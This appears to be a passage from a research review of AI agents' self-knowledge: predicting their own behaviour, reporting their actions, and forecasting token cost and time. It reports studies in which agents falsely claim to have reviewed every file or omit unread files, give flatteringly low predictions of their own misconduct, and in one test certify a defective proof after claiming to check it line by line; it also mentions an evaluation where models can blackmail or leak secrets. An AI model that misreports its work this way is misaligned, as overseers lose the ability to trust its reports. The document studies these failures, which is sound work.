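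A stricter test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own results better than another model can with the same information. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had a slight advantage of this kind in question answering, but there is little sign so far that agents do. When GPT and Gemini both judged GPT's patches, each had an AUROC of 0.55. On Gemini's patches, Gemini had 0.57 and GPT 0.39, but 25 tasks are far too few to draw conclusions from that difference. Suvarna and colleagues made a much larger comparison and found that the judge's ability mattered, but whether it was judging its own work did not.

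This is a reason for a supervisor who wants a second opinion on a finished patch to use the strongest model available, whether or not it wrote the patch. It also means that Kaddour and colleagues' 73%, 77% and 61% measure how the same model rates a patch on reading it, rather than how the agent that wrote the patch would have rated it. Barkan and colleagues' figures are closer to the agent's own rating, and they were also too high.

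## Predicting and reporting the agent's own actions

Experiments published in 2026 give little support to two expectations about agents. The first is that an agent might predict its own actions better than its success, because it has much more control over whether it rewrites a failing test than over whether its patch passes hidden tests, which also depends on the tests. The second is that reporting its actions after the run should be easier still, because the trajectory contains the answer.

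### Asking models what they would do

Blandfort and Pawar ran their nine evaluations on twelve model configurations. Six were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with reasoning on and off. Some evaluations are short exchanges that test factual accuracy, demographic bias or lying under pressure. Others are agent tasks, including one in which the model works for an airline and a customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids.

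For example, to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the researchers have the model answer multiple-choice questions in an academic subject. Whenever it is right, the user insists that a different option is correct. The model's sycophancy rate for that subject is the share of correct answers it then abandons. Separately, the researchers describe this situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

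They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of +1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measurements, and 0 means that they don't track them at all. Like AUROC, correlation ignores a constant error, so a model could put every rate 30 points too low and still score +1. A model that predicts the same rate every time scores 0, as Llama-3.3-70B did on the sycophancy test by predicting that it would never give in on any subject.

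The table shows average correlations across models and evaluations:

| Information given | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | the model, about itself | +0.04 |
| | the model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | the model, about itself | +0.19 |
| | an outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | +0.28 |
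| The exact test items | the model, about itself | +0.24 |
| | the model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| | other models, about themselves (average) | +0.35 |
| None from the model | other models' measured behaviour (average) | +0.53 |

The models' predictions about themselves improved from +0.04 to +0.24 as they were given more information. But at every level of information, some other predictor did at least as well without using the model's knowledge of itself.

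### Why a raw correlation proves little

On factual accuracy, models that saw the exact questions predicted their own scores by subject with a correlation of +0.43. This may not reflect self-knowledge, because their answers about AI agents in general correlated with those scores almost as strongly (+0.40), and other models' measured scores correlated more strongly (+0.83). Some subjects are hard for nearly every model, so a forecaster who knows which ones can predict any model's scores fairly well.

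Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", while showing the same items, tests whether a model's predictions draw on knowledge specific to itself. If they do, the change should make them worse. It didn't. Predictions were 0.03 better with the general question, with a 95% interval from 0.10 better to 0.03 worse.

Averaging the other models' answers probably explains some of the gap between +0.35 and +0.24, because individual errors partly cancel and an average of many forecasts usually beats a single one. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the others, so a model's description of itself fitted the other models nearly as well.

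Noisy measurements can also lower a correlation. If a model's rate is measured on 20 questions, some of its variation is due to chance, and even a perfect forecaster would have a correlation below +1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation, and dropped the cases where it was below about 0.71. In the median case, predictions from the exact items reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of why the correlations were low.

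The ceiling also helps to show how much there was for a model to know about itself. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's rates and other models' average rates, and $c$ is the ceiling, the share of reliable variation specific to that model is roughly

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

This was about 0.04 for factual accuracy, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little, because there was hardly any to show. It was about 0.97 for policy violations by the airline agent, where models differ greatly and self-knowledge would be valuable.

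However, predictions from the exact items still carried a small amount of information after accounting for other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of +0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20). This could be self-knowledge, or the model could have read the items well in ways that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect. A developer who has already measured several similar models should use those results before asking a new model about itself, but the evidence doesn't show that the new model has no self-knowledge.

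### The flattering shift

Models predicted different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact items. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever they were asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the claims they fixed in advance.

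They recommend asking about AI agents in general when nobody can measure the behaviour directly. This removes much of the flattering bias in models' predictions about themselves, but it does not make the errors smaller. When models predicted from a description, their predictions about themselves averaged 19 points too low, and their predictions about agents in general averaged 7 points too low. The typical size of the error, ignoring its direction, was 25 points for the first question and 27 for the second. On a test that offers models more exam points for choosing a wrong answer, predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high, while models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low.

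The wording probably matters because models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy. In a follow-up experiment, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same text asked about a typical AI agent. The denials were stronger when the question named the misconduct. The average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted for itself fell from 75% to 0% when the question described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points.

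These zeros could be honest mistakes or deliberate concealment of misconduct. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from survey research. They gave models a list of behaviours and asked only how many they would engage in, so that the answer wouldn't reveal which ones. Comparing counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour should give its predicted rate. The rates predicted this way had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. If the models had known their rates and concealed them, there should have been some correlation. The simpler explanation is that the models didn't know their rates, though the researchers say they can't fully rule out strategic misreporting.

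### Long runs are hard for anyone to forecast

The models' predictions were especially weak for policy violations by the airline agent, at +0.11 even with the items in view. An airline item shows only the opening of a conversation that may last 40 steps, whereas a multiple-choice item contains everything the model will see. To predict how often it will break the rules, the model has to guess how the customer will pressure it, what the booking system will return and how it will respond each time.

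An outside analyst with the model's record on similar tasks did no better, scoring −0.12, and predictions based on the average behaviour of other models scored only −0.09. Since every forecaster failed, the agent's failure may be due to the runs being hard to predict from the start rather than to a lack of self-knowledge.

Each correlation on this evaluation also rests on only seven situations, so its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, when there is no true relationship. Averaging over the 11 models with usable results would reduce the standard error to about 0.12 if their results were independent, but they all faced the same seven situations. The observed +0.11 is compatible with a true correlation of zero or a modest positive one.

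Testing a model in short scenarios sometimes predicted its behavior better than asking it what it would do. One evaluation puts models in fictional companies where they can resort to blackmail or leak secrets. The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at +0.19 when they were given a description of the evaluation and +0.18 when they were given the full scenario. When a separate model wrote short scenarios from the description and the researchers counted what the tested model did in them, the correlation was +0.56. Averaged over all nine evaluations, however, this method reached only +0.14, and it took much more compute than asking.

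### Evidence that models know something about themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) defend the opposite view, that language models have some privileged access to themselves. They fine-tuned (further trained) models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second word, before writing them. They then fine-tuned a different model to make the same predictions about the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted properties of its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted them with 31.8% accuracy. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through more fine-tuning, its predictions about itself changed to match.

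The other model had been given the same kind of evidence, so this result supports self-knowledge better than a raw correlation would. Blandfort and Pawar object that a model trained on a limited number of examples is a weaker baseline than the measured behaviour of many models, but a 17-point gap is still large.

A model could predict its own behavior through self-simulation, by working out internally what it would say and then reporting a property of that answer. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of something similar in a side experiment. They showed models factual questions and asked each to predict how a different, named model would score. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own scores (+0.28) better than the named model's scores (+0.21). Reading a question seems to start the model's own attempt at it, which then affects the prediction. This result came from development data, and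 an apparent advantage for self-prediction on the same evaluation largely disappeared in the final test.

Self-simulation can work for the second word of a reply, because the model has nearly computed it by the time it finishes reading the prompt. The model has no such computation to draw on when predicting in how many of 100 conversations it would give in, or how a 40-step run would end. Binder and colleagues' results fit this limit. Their method failed on long outputs, and the model predicted its own sycophancy no better than the other model did (74.5% against 76.5%). Their finding is therefore mostly compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. A model with special training can predict features of its next short reply, while an ordinary model asked about its general tendencies mostly describes what AI assistants are like.

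Fine-tuning an agent to give it self-knowledge can also change how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour, and the training changed that behaviour. A trained model's self-descriptions could therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training.

Results from other tests of privileged access also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used models' explanations of their answers to predict their behaviour, then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations were more useful for prediction. Reasoning text that outsiders can't see might explain this advantage in reasoning models, but Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text, also had it.

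*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines how small changes to a prompt affect a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers also trained models to predict whether such edits would change the models' own behaviour, and the predictions improved even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A different model trained to make the same predictions did equally well, so the improvement is not evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the results on this question as mixed.

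*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether a model can detect changes to its own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a word such as "dust", added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept on about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. It never claimed to notice an injected thought in 100 trials without one, and the injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

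These experiments show that some of the model's reports about itself depend on its internal state, but that such reports usually fail. They didn't test predictions of actions, so they don't show that the model can predict how often it would give in to a user.

Researchers also disagree about what the model notices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model would pass Lindsey's test if it detected only that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Claude Opus 4.1 might have done better, but Singh and colleagues had no access to its internals.

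In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its account of a past output therefore depended on earlier internal states as well as on the text. An agent doesn't need access to such states to report which files it opened, because its tool calls are written out in the trajectory.

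### What agents say they have read

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents use that record. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, contains five review jobs:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
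- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 files)

Each job asks for a short written result and a statement of how the agent scoped its review. Each of the five jobs fits within the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so those agents had room to read everything. The researchers also tested four open-weight models. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three jobs involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

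An agent overclaimed if it reported reading a file in full when the file was untouched, whether it had lied, lost count or written a stock phrase. Before the runs, the researchers identified the lines in each file that appear in no other file. A program later searched the output of the agent's tools for these lines and counted a file as touched if even one of them had appeared. This is generous to the agents, since a one-line search result is enough to credit them with a whole file. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

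In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The misleading reports either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. The researchers had also planted one to four serious defects in each job and checked which ones the agent found:

| How the run ended | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.4% |
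| Files left untouched, and the report said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Files left untouched, and the report didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Files left untouched, but the report claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, and hardly ever otherwise, so the false claim itself didn't cause the misses.

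Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof check, where defects were hardest to find. But when an agent admits this, the reader knows that something may be missing. In one admission, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 unread proofs in one folder. A reader could have assigned those 113 to someone else.

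Counting only false statements would make some models look better than they are. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in just 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in another 65.9% it did not mention that its review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap (41%) or falsely claimed a full review (59%). Some reports that omitted the gap contained only true statements. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

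These rates don't carry over to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs tedious to review thoroughly, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. They also relied on a model to judge each report. When they had the same judge repeat its verdicts eight times, the verdicts were unanimous on 91.1% of the incomplete runs, so the judge is consistent, though it could be consistently wrong. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or merely left out the gap, so the 80.4% figure is more reliable than the split between the two. There is less evidence from ordinary use, but Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the episodes of misalignment.

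Getting agents to read more reduced the number of misleading reports, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to warn the reader. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required the agent to hand parts of the job to subagents, additional agents working under it, or forbade this. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports therefore fell from about 276 to 183 per 600 runs.

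### Is a false "I reviewed every file" a calibration error?

In one run of the proof check, Claude Sonnet 5 touched 1 of the 240 files and reported reading all 240 in full. In one run of the release decision, Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of 221 files and reported reading all of them, "not a sample". Both models made these claims without qualification, which is much like giving them a probability of 100%.

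On that reading, the claims are badly calibrated. Agents made 409 false claims of a full review. Even if all 366 agents that did touch every file had also claimed one, only 366 of 775 claims, or 47%, would have been true. The agents stated 100% confidence and were right at most 47% of the time, so they were overconfident by at least 53 percentage points. This resembles their overconfidence about task success.

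But the remedy is different. A supervisor could sort nearly all claims like "I reviewed every file" into true and false with little effort by comparing each one with the tool calls. Recalibrating, by reading each such claim as a 47% chance, would be right on average but, like Agent B's estimates in the ten-task example, wouldn't help her decide which reviews to repeat. Recalibration makes more sense for predicting whether a patch will pass hidden tests, because the trajectory doesn't contain the answer.

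A calibrated agent could still report badly. Suppose it ended every review with "there is a 47% chance that I read every file", and this was true 47% of the time. It would have no calibration error, and by Smyth and colleagues' criterion it wouldn't have overclaimed. The user could still fairly ask why it hadn't checked. An agent can reasonably report uncertainty about hidden tests, but if it is unsure which files it opened, that is usually because it hasn't checked.

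The false claim is both a reporting error and a calibration error, but the reporting error is more basic because the trajectory contradicts the statement whatever the agent's confidence was. The calibration error appears only once someone translates the statement into a probability, which may not match any estimate the agent would have given. Even in the run with 1 file out of 240, a reader can't tell from the wording whether the agent was mistaken or misstated its confidence. The agent may also have written what such reports usually contain without making any estimate. An experimenter could find out more by asking for a probability separately, once with the record in view and once after telling the agent to count the files. Smyth and colleagues avoided questioning the agents after the run, to keep the setting natural.

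The case is harder when an agent delegates work. An agent that gives 50 files to a subagent may get back only a summary saying that all were read. The combined record could show that the subagent skipped ten, but the main agent may never have seen that part. If it repeats the summary as fact, it is trusting a source too much, which is closer to ordinary miscalibration. It could still have attributed the claim to the subagent or asked for a list of the files.

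Calibration applies even less well to omissions. The agent that compiled 221 modules and opened 136 never claimed to have read them all, so there is no confidence to score. A study that measured only calibration would have missed the 213 runs in which agents did not mention the gap.

A log of tool calls isn't enough to verify every claim an agent makes about its own actions. In one proof-checking test, researchers gave a model a single file containing a proof with a defective step and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct textbook form, certified the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line. The log would confirm that the model had opened the file, but not whether it had checked the argument.

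## Estimating tokens, money and time

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so at every step the agent's software resends the whole conversation, including the task, the agent's earlier messages and everything its tools have returned. Providers bill for this text each time as input tokens. The tokens the model writes, called output tokens, are a small share of the total.

Suppose the first call contains $L$ input tokens and each step adds $g$ more. Over $K$ calls, the total input is

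$$KL + g\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

With $L$ = 5,000 and $g$ = 1,000, an agent that takes 20 steps uses 290,000 input tokens in total, although its conversation is only 24,000 tokens long at the last step. Doubling the number of steps to 40 multiplies the total by 3.4, to 980,000.

The cost of reading something also depends on when the agent reads it. A 10,000-token log file that arrives after step 3 of 20 goes back to the model 17 more times and adds 170,000 tokens to the bill. The same file after step 18 adds 20,000. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, write this as an exact rule for two consecutive stretches of a run, A and B:

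$$C_{A+B} = (n_A+n_B)\,L_A + b_A + b_B + n_B\,g_A$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls in a stretch, $L_A$ is the input length at the start of A, $g_A$ is how much the conversation grows during A, and $b$ is what the stretch uses beyond re-reading its starting text. The last term is what A adds to B's usage. In one set of GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench Verified, input made up 99% of all tokens.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of such bills. It ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in one turn.

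The price of a token depends on whether it is new input, stored input or output. Providers store text that a model has already processed and charge less when the model reads it again. At the GPT-5 prices that Bai and colleagues list, a million tokens cost $1.25 as new input, $0.125 as stored input and $10 as output. Even with the discount, re-read text made up the largest part of the cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, from setup to the final summary. The most expensive individual steps were those that added new input, such as a file or a set of test results.

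### How much there is to predict

Total tokens differed by up to 30 times between two runs of the same task by the same agent. Typically, the highest total among the four runs was about twice the lowest. If token use within a task is roughly lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), a twofold gap among four runs implies a standard deviation of about a third on the log scale, so about two thirds of runs would fall within a factor of 1.4 of the task's usual total.

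The differences between tasks were much larger. The task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Random variation between runs limits how well anyone can forecast a single run, but an agent that could recognise a task likely to use many tokens could still give its user a useful estimate.

Experienced developers' estimates of how long a task would take a person only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. SWE-bench Verified includes developers' ratings of how long each task would take a professional. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 with token use (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order). Agents used more tokens on about 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes than on the average task rated over an hour.

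When Bai and colleagues ranked each agent's four runs of a task by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model. When agents don't foresee failure, much of the resulting waste comes from continuing work they won't finish.

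### Asking for a number of tokens

Bai and colleagues tested whether agents could forecast their own token use. They gave each agent a task with its usual tools and told it to estimate how many tokens a fix would take, without making the fix. The agent could search the code and run the existing tests. It then forecast input and output tokens separately for each phase. The prompt contained one worked example, and the team collected three forecasts per task from each model.

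The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached for output tokens. Forecasts this weak are little help in setting a budget. Even after an ideal linear correction, they reduce the root-mean-square error by only 8% compared with giving every task the same figure, since $\sqrt{1-0.39^2}$ is 0.92.

Every model underestimated its token use on most tasks. The forecasts for input tokens were the worst, staying within a narrow range while actual use ran into the millions. This may be because each step takes in everything before it as input again, as the formula for total input shows. An agent that expects 20 steps and takes 40 will therefore underestimate its output by half, but its input by about 70%. To forecast input well, it has to predict how many extra steps its mistakes will add.

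Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the worked example to check whether its estimate of about 1.27 million tokens had caused the low figures by giving agents a number to copy. They used the two models that still gave estimates without an example. The underestimates got worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had been helping.

The forecasts also cost money. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32%. The forecasts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 were not the best, and they cost more than twice as much as the task, so running the task would have been a cheaper way to learn its price.

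### Ranges and the option of "impossible"

A single figure before the start leaves out two things that a budget holder needs: how uncertain the estimate is, and how it changes as the work goes on. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, collected both. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An agent does a task with no mention of a budget, and the researchers record the trajectory and the cost of each turn.
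2. They replay the trajectory to the same model up to the end of turn 1, then up to turn 2, and so on, stopping before the last turn.
3. At each point, they tell the model how much it has used so far and what the limit is. The model gives a range for the cost still to come, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the task can no longer succeed within the limit.
4. They compare the answer with what the recorded run went on to use and whether it succeeded.

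Replaying the run separates the cost of the work from the cost of estimating, which an agent questioned during its work would mix together.

The team tested five models in four environments. Three have limits on tokens or turns: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, which asks questions that need several searches; and SWE-bench. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates an electronics business using sales data from a real distributor. The agent orders stock and manages cash, and has to forecast dollars, weeks and storage space. For the token tasks, the researchers counted only the new tokens in each turn, meaning those the agent wrote or read for the first time. The bill would also include re-read context, so it would be larger and harder to forecast.

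In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the actual cost was above the predicted range more often than below it. A few of these misses could come from models reporting what they believed, because when costs have a long upper tail, asking for a tight range encourages a low one. This doesn't explain the models' optimism about whether they could succeed. In runs that went on to fail, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

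Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating (correlation of about 0.35). On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate (76%), but its ranges contained the actual value 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Seeing more of the run helped some models and hurt others. When the researchers counted all of a model's answers instead of only the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro got much better at judging feasibility on Sokoban, while Qwen3-235B got worse on SWE-bench.

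In Warehouse, the team also compared the models with a simple rule that assumes each remaining turn will use as much money or storage space as the average turn so far. The models beat this rule for storage space in most cases, especially early on, but the rule was often about as good for dollars.

### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Late warnings can still save money. Lin, Wang and colleagues worked out what would have happened if a supervisor had ended each run as soon as the model answered "impossible":

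| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The stopping rule probably explains how savings can reach 64% even though models recognise failure only near the end. The rule stops a run the first time the model answers "impossible", even if the model would change its answer at the next turn. If a model calls a doomed task feasible 70% of the time at each turn, and its answers are independent, it will say "impossible" at least once within five turns in 83% of runs.

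The rule ends a run after a single "impossible" answer, so it also stops some runs that would have succeeded. The false-abort rate is the share of checkpoints in successful runs at which the model wrongly answered "impossible", not the share of successful runs that the rule would end. If each run had ten checkpoints and errors were independent, a rate of 6.6% would end about half of all successful runs. Success rates fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so the false alarms must have clustered within runs. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a loss of 4 points is about one success in twelve. Whether the rule is worth using depends on the value of the lost successes compared with the value of the tokens saved.

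A company should expect smaller savings than these, for three reasons. In Warehouse, one of the two environments with the largest savings, the researchers set half the targets out of reach. On Search-R1, where runs are short, the rule saved almost nothing. The percentages also leave out the cost of asking. Asking after every turn means sending the whole conversation to the model again each time, which roughly doubles the input tokens, though most of them would be billed at the discounted rate. Asking every fifth turn would be much cheaper but lose some of the savings.

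### Training a model to estimate

Lin, Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on Sokoban. They fine-tuned it on correct answers, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded narrow ranges containing the actual value.

Fine-tuning alone raised the model's accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were feasible, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and some of the gain must have come from learning to answer in the required form. The researchers conclude that the model could already judge feasibility and only needed to learn how to express it.

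The ranges were harder to predict. The untrained model's ranges contained the actual cost 10.5% of the time. After both stages of training, coverage was 47%, and the middle of the range was typically 28% away from the actual cost. Training on very wide ranges raised coverage above 90%, but the typical error was then 170%. After reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage, the model either answered "impossible" to everything or gave answers in an invalid form.

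Coverage on the other tasks varied, reaching 79% on Warehouse and 57% on Search-R1. On SWE-bench, the task closest to everyday agent work, the model gave valid answers only about half the time and never produced a range that contained the actual value. Training mostly did not transfer to different tasks, where models kept 17% to 36% of their score on the task they were trained on.

### Forecasting from past runs

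Ouyang and colleagues built TokenCast, a set of statistical models that predicts an agent's token use without asking the agent for an estimate. The models are trained on past runs and use information an outside program can observe: the length of the request, the recent tool calls and their results, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list, and how long the agent has gone without progress. TokenCast updates its prediction after every call. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions take about 33 milliseconds of computing time per run and no extra calls to a language model.

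The team recorded 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models. They compared TokenCast with the agent's own forecast and with a forecaster that ignores the task and always gives the median of past runs by the same model on the same benchmark. The table gives the average error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens:

| Model | Before: past median | Before: agent | Before: TokenCast | During: past median | During: agent | During: TokenCast |
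|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 173 | 124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 | 218 | 214 | 152 |

Before the run, the agents' forecasts were 12% to 22% better than the past median, a real but small gain. Across the TokenCast team's four benchmarks, the error of TokenCast's forecasts before the run was on average 2.2% higher than that of the best competing method.

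TokenCast and the agents differed more during the run. TokenCast's forecasts of the remaining cost were 30% to 54% better than the past median, while the agents' were only 2% to 13% better. The agents could see the same trajectory, including the failed commands and repeated edits, but made little use of it. Mid-run estimates of success also changed a great deal without becoming much more informative.

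Ouyang and colleagues also asked the agents for ranges that should contain the actual cost 90% of the time. At the start of a task, the ranges contained it 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide and reached 82.0%. TokenCast had an advantage, because the team had adjusted its ranges using earlier outcomes but not the agents'. A supervisor could widen an agent's ranges in the same way.

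A forecaster of this kind needs records of similar tasks. On a type of task that TokenCast had never seen, its error during the run was 47% higher than the agent's own, but after training on 20 tasks of that type, it was 15% lower. An agent's own estimate is therefore most useful for the first few tasks of a new type, before those records exist.

In a replay of 288 GPT-5.4 runs, using the forecasts to decide which runs to stop took 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and as many runs reached their end. The replay did not measure how many of those runs solved the task.

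### A budget built on the median

Some problems with budgets arise even when the agent makes no errors. In a hypothetical example, the token use of a task is lognormal, with a median of 1 million tokens and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. An agent that knows this distribution exactly, but nothing else about the particular task, forecasts 1 million tokens every time. This is the correct median forecast, since half of the runs use more and half use less.

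A manager multiplies the forecast by 100 tasks and sets aside 100 million tokens. The average cost of a task is not 1 million, however, but

$$1\text{ million} \times e^{1^2/2} \approx 1.65\text{ million},$$

because a few very expensive runs pull it up. The expected bill is 165 million tokens, and the budget is 39% short of it.

To be safe, the manager stops every run that reaches twice the estimate, which 24% of runs do. Average token use falls to 1.11 million per task, but 44% of those tokens go to runs that are stopped before they finish.

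The size of these effects depends on the spread. With a standard deviation of 0.7, which is probably closer to that of GPT-5.4's runs on SWE-bench Verified, the budget would be 22% short and 16% of runs would exceed twice the estimate.

The agent in this example answered the wrong question well. For a single task, the manager should ask for a high percentile, meaning a figure that the cost will stay below in, say, 90% of cases:

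| Figure | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 million |
| Mean | 1.65 million |
| 80th percentile | 2.32 million |
| 90th percentile | 3.60 million |
| 95th percentile | 5.18 million |

For 100 tasks, she shouldn't add up the 90th percentiles, which would give 360 million tokens. Runs that use few tokens partly offset runs that use many, and if token use is independent across tasks, a budget of about 195 million would be enough nine times out of ten.

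She should also ask for a new estimate during the run, and not just subtract the tokens used from the original one. With token use distributed this way, the more a run has used, the more it is likely to still need. When a run has used its estimated 1 million tokens, subtraction leaves zero. But only the half of runs that use the most tokens get this far, and half of those will use at least another 0.96 million. Among the runs that reach 2 million, half will need at least 1.2 million more.

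Real agents' estimates add error to this calculation. If an agent's 90% ranges contain only about half of the outcomes, they are too narrow to use as limits. A manager with many past runs on record can use the 90th percentile of those runs instead. If she has only a few, she can check how far the actual figures exceeded the agent's upper estimates and raise the new upper estimates accordingly.

When a few tasks cost far more than the rest, even perfect median forecasts add up to less than the actual bill, so a low total doesn't prove that the agent was biased. But such forecasts would be too low on only half of the tasks. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, every model's forecasts were too low on most tasks, so those agents did underestimate.

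### How long will it take?

For time, models often make the opposite error and overestimate. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would need for 68 short jobs, such as writing a function or summarising an article, and then timed them. Most of the jobs took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long.

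The study's headline figure of 4 to 7 times comes from these results and doesn't hold for all four models. The median estimates of the two small open-weight models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were too short, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration. Their estimates also had no clear relation to how long the jobs took. OLMo3-7B overestimated the time for easy jobs, but its estimates for the hardest ones were 0.39 times the actual duration.

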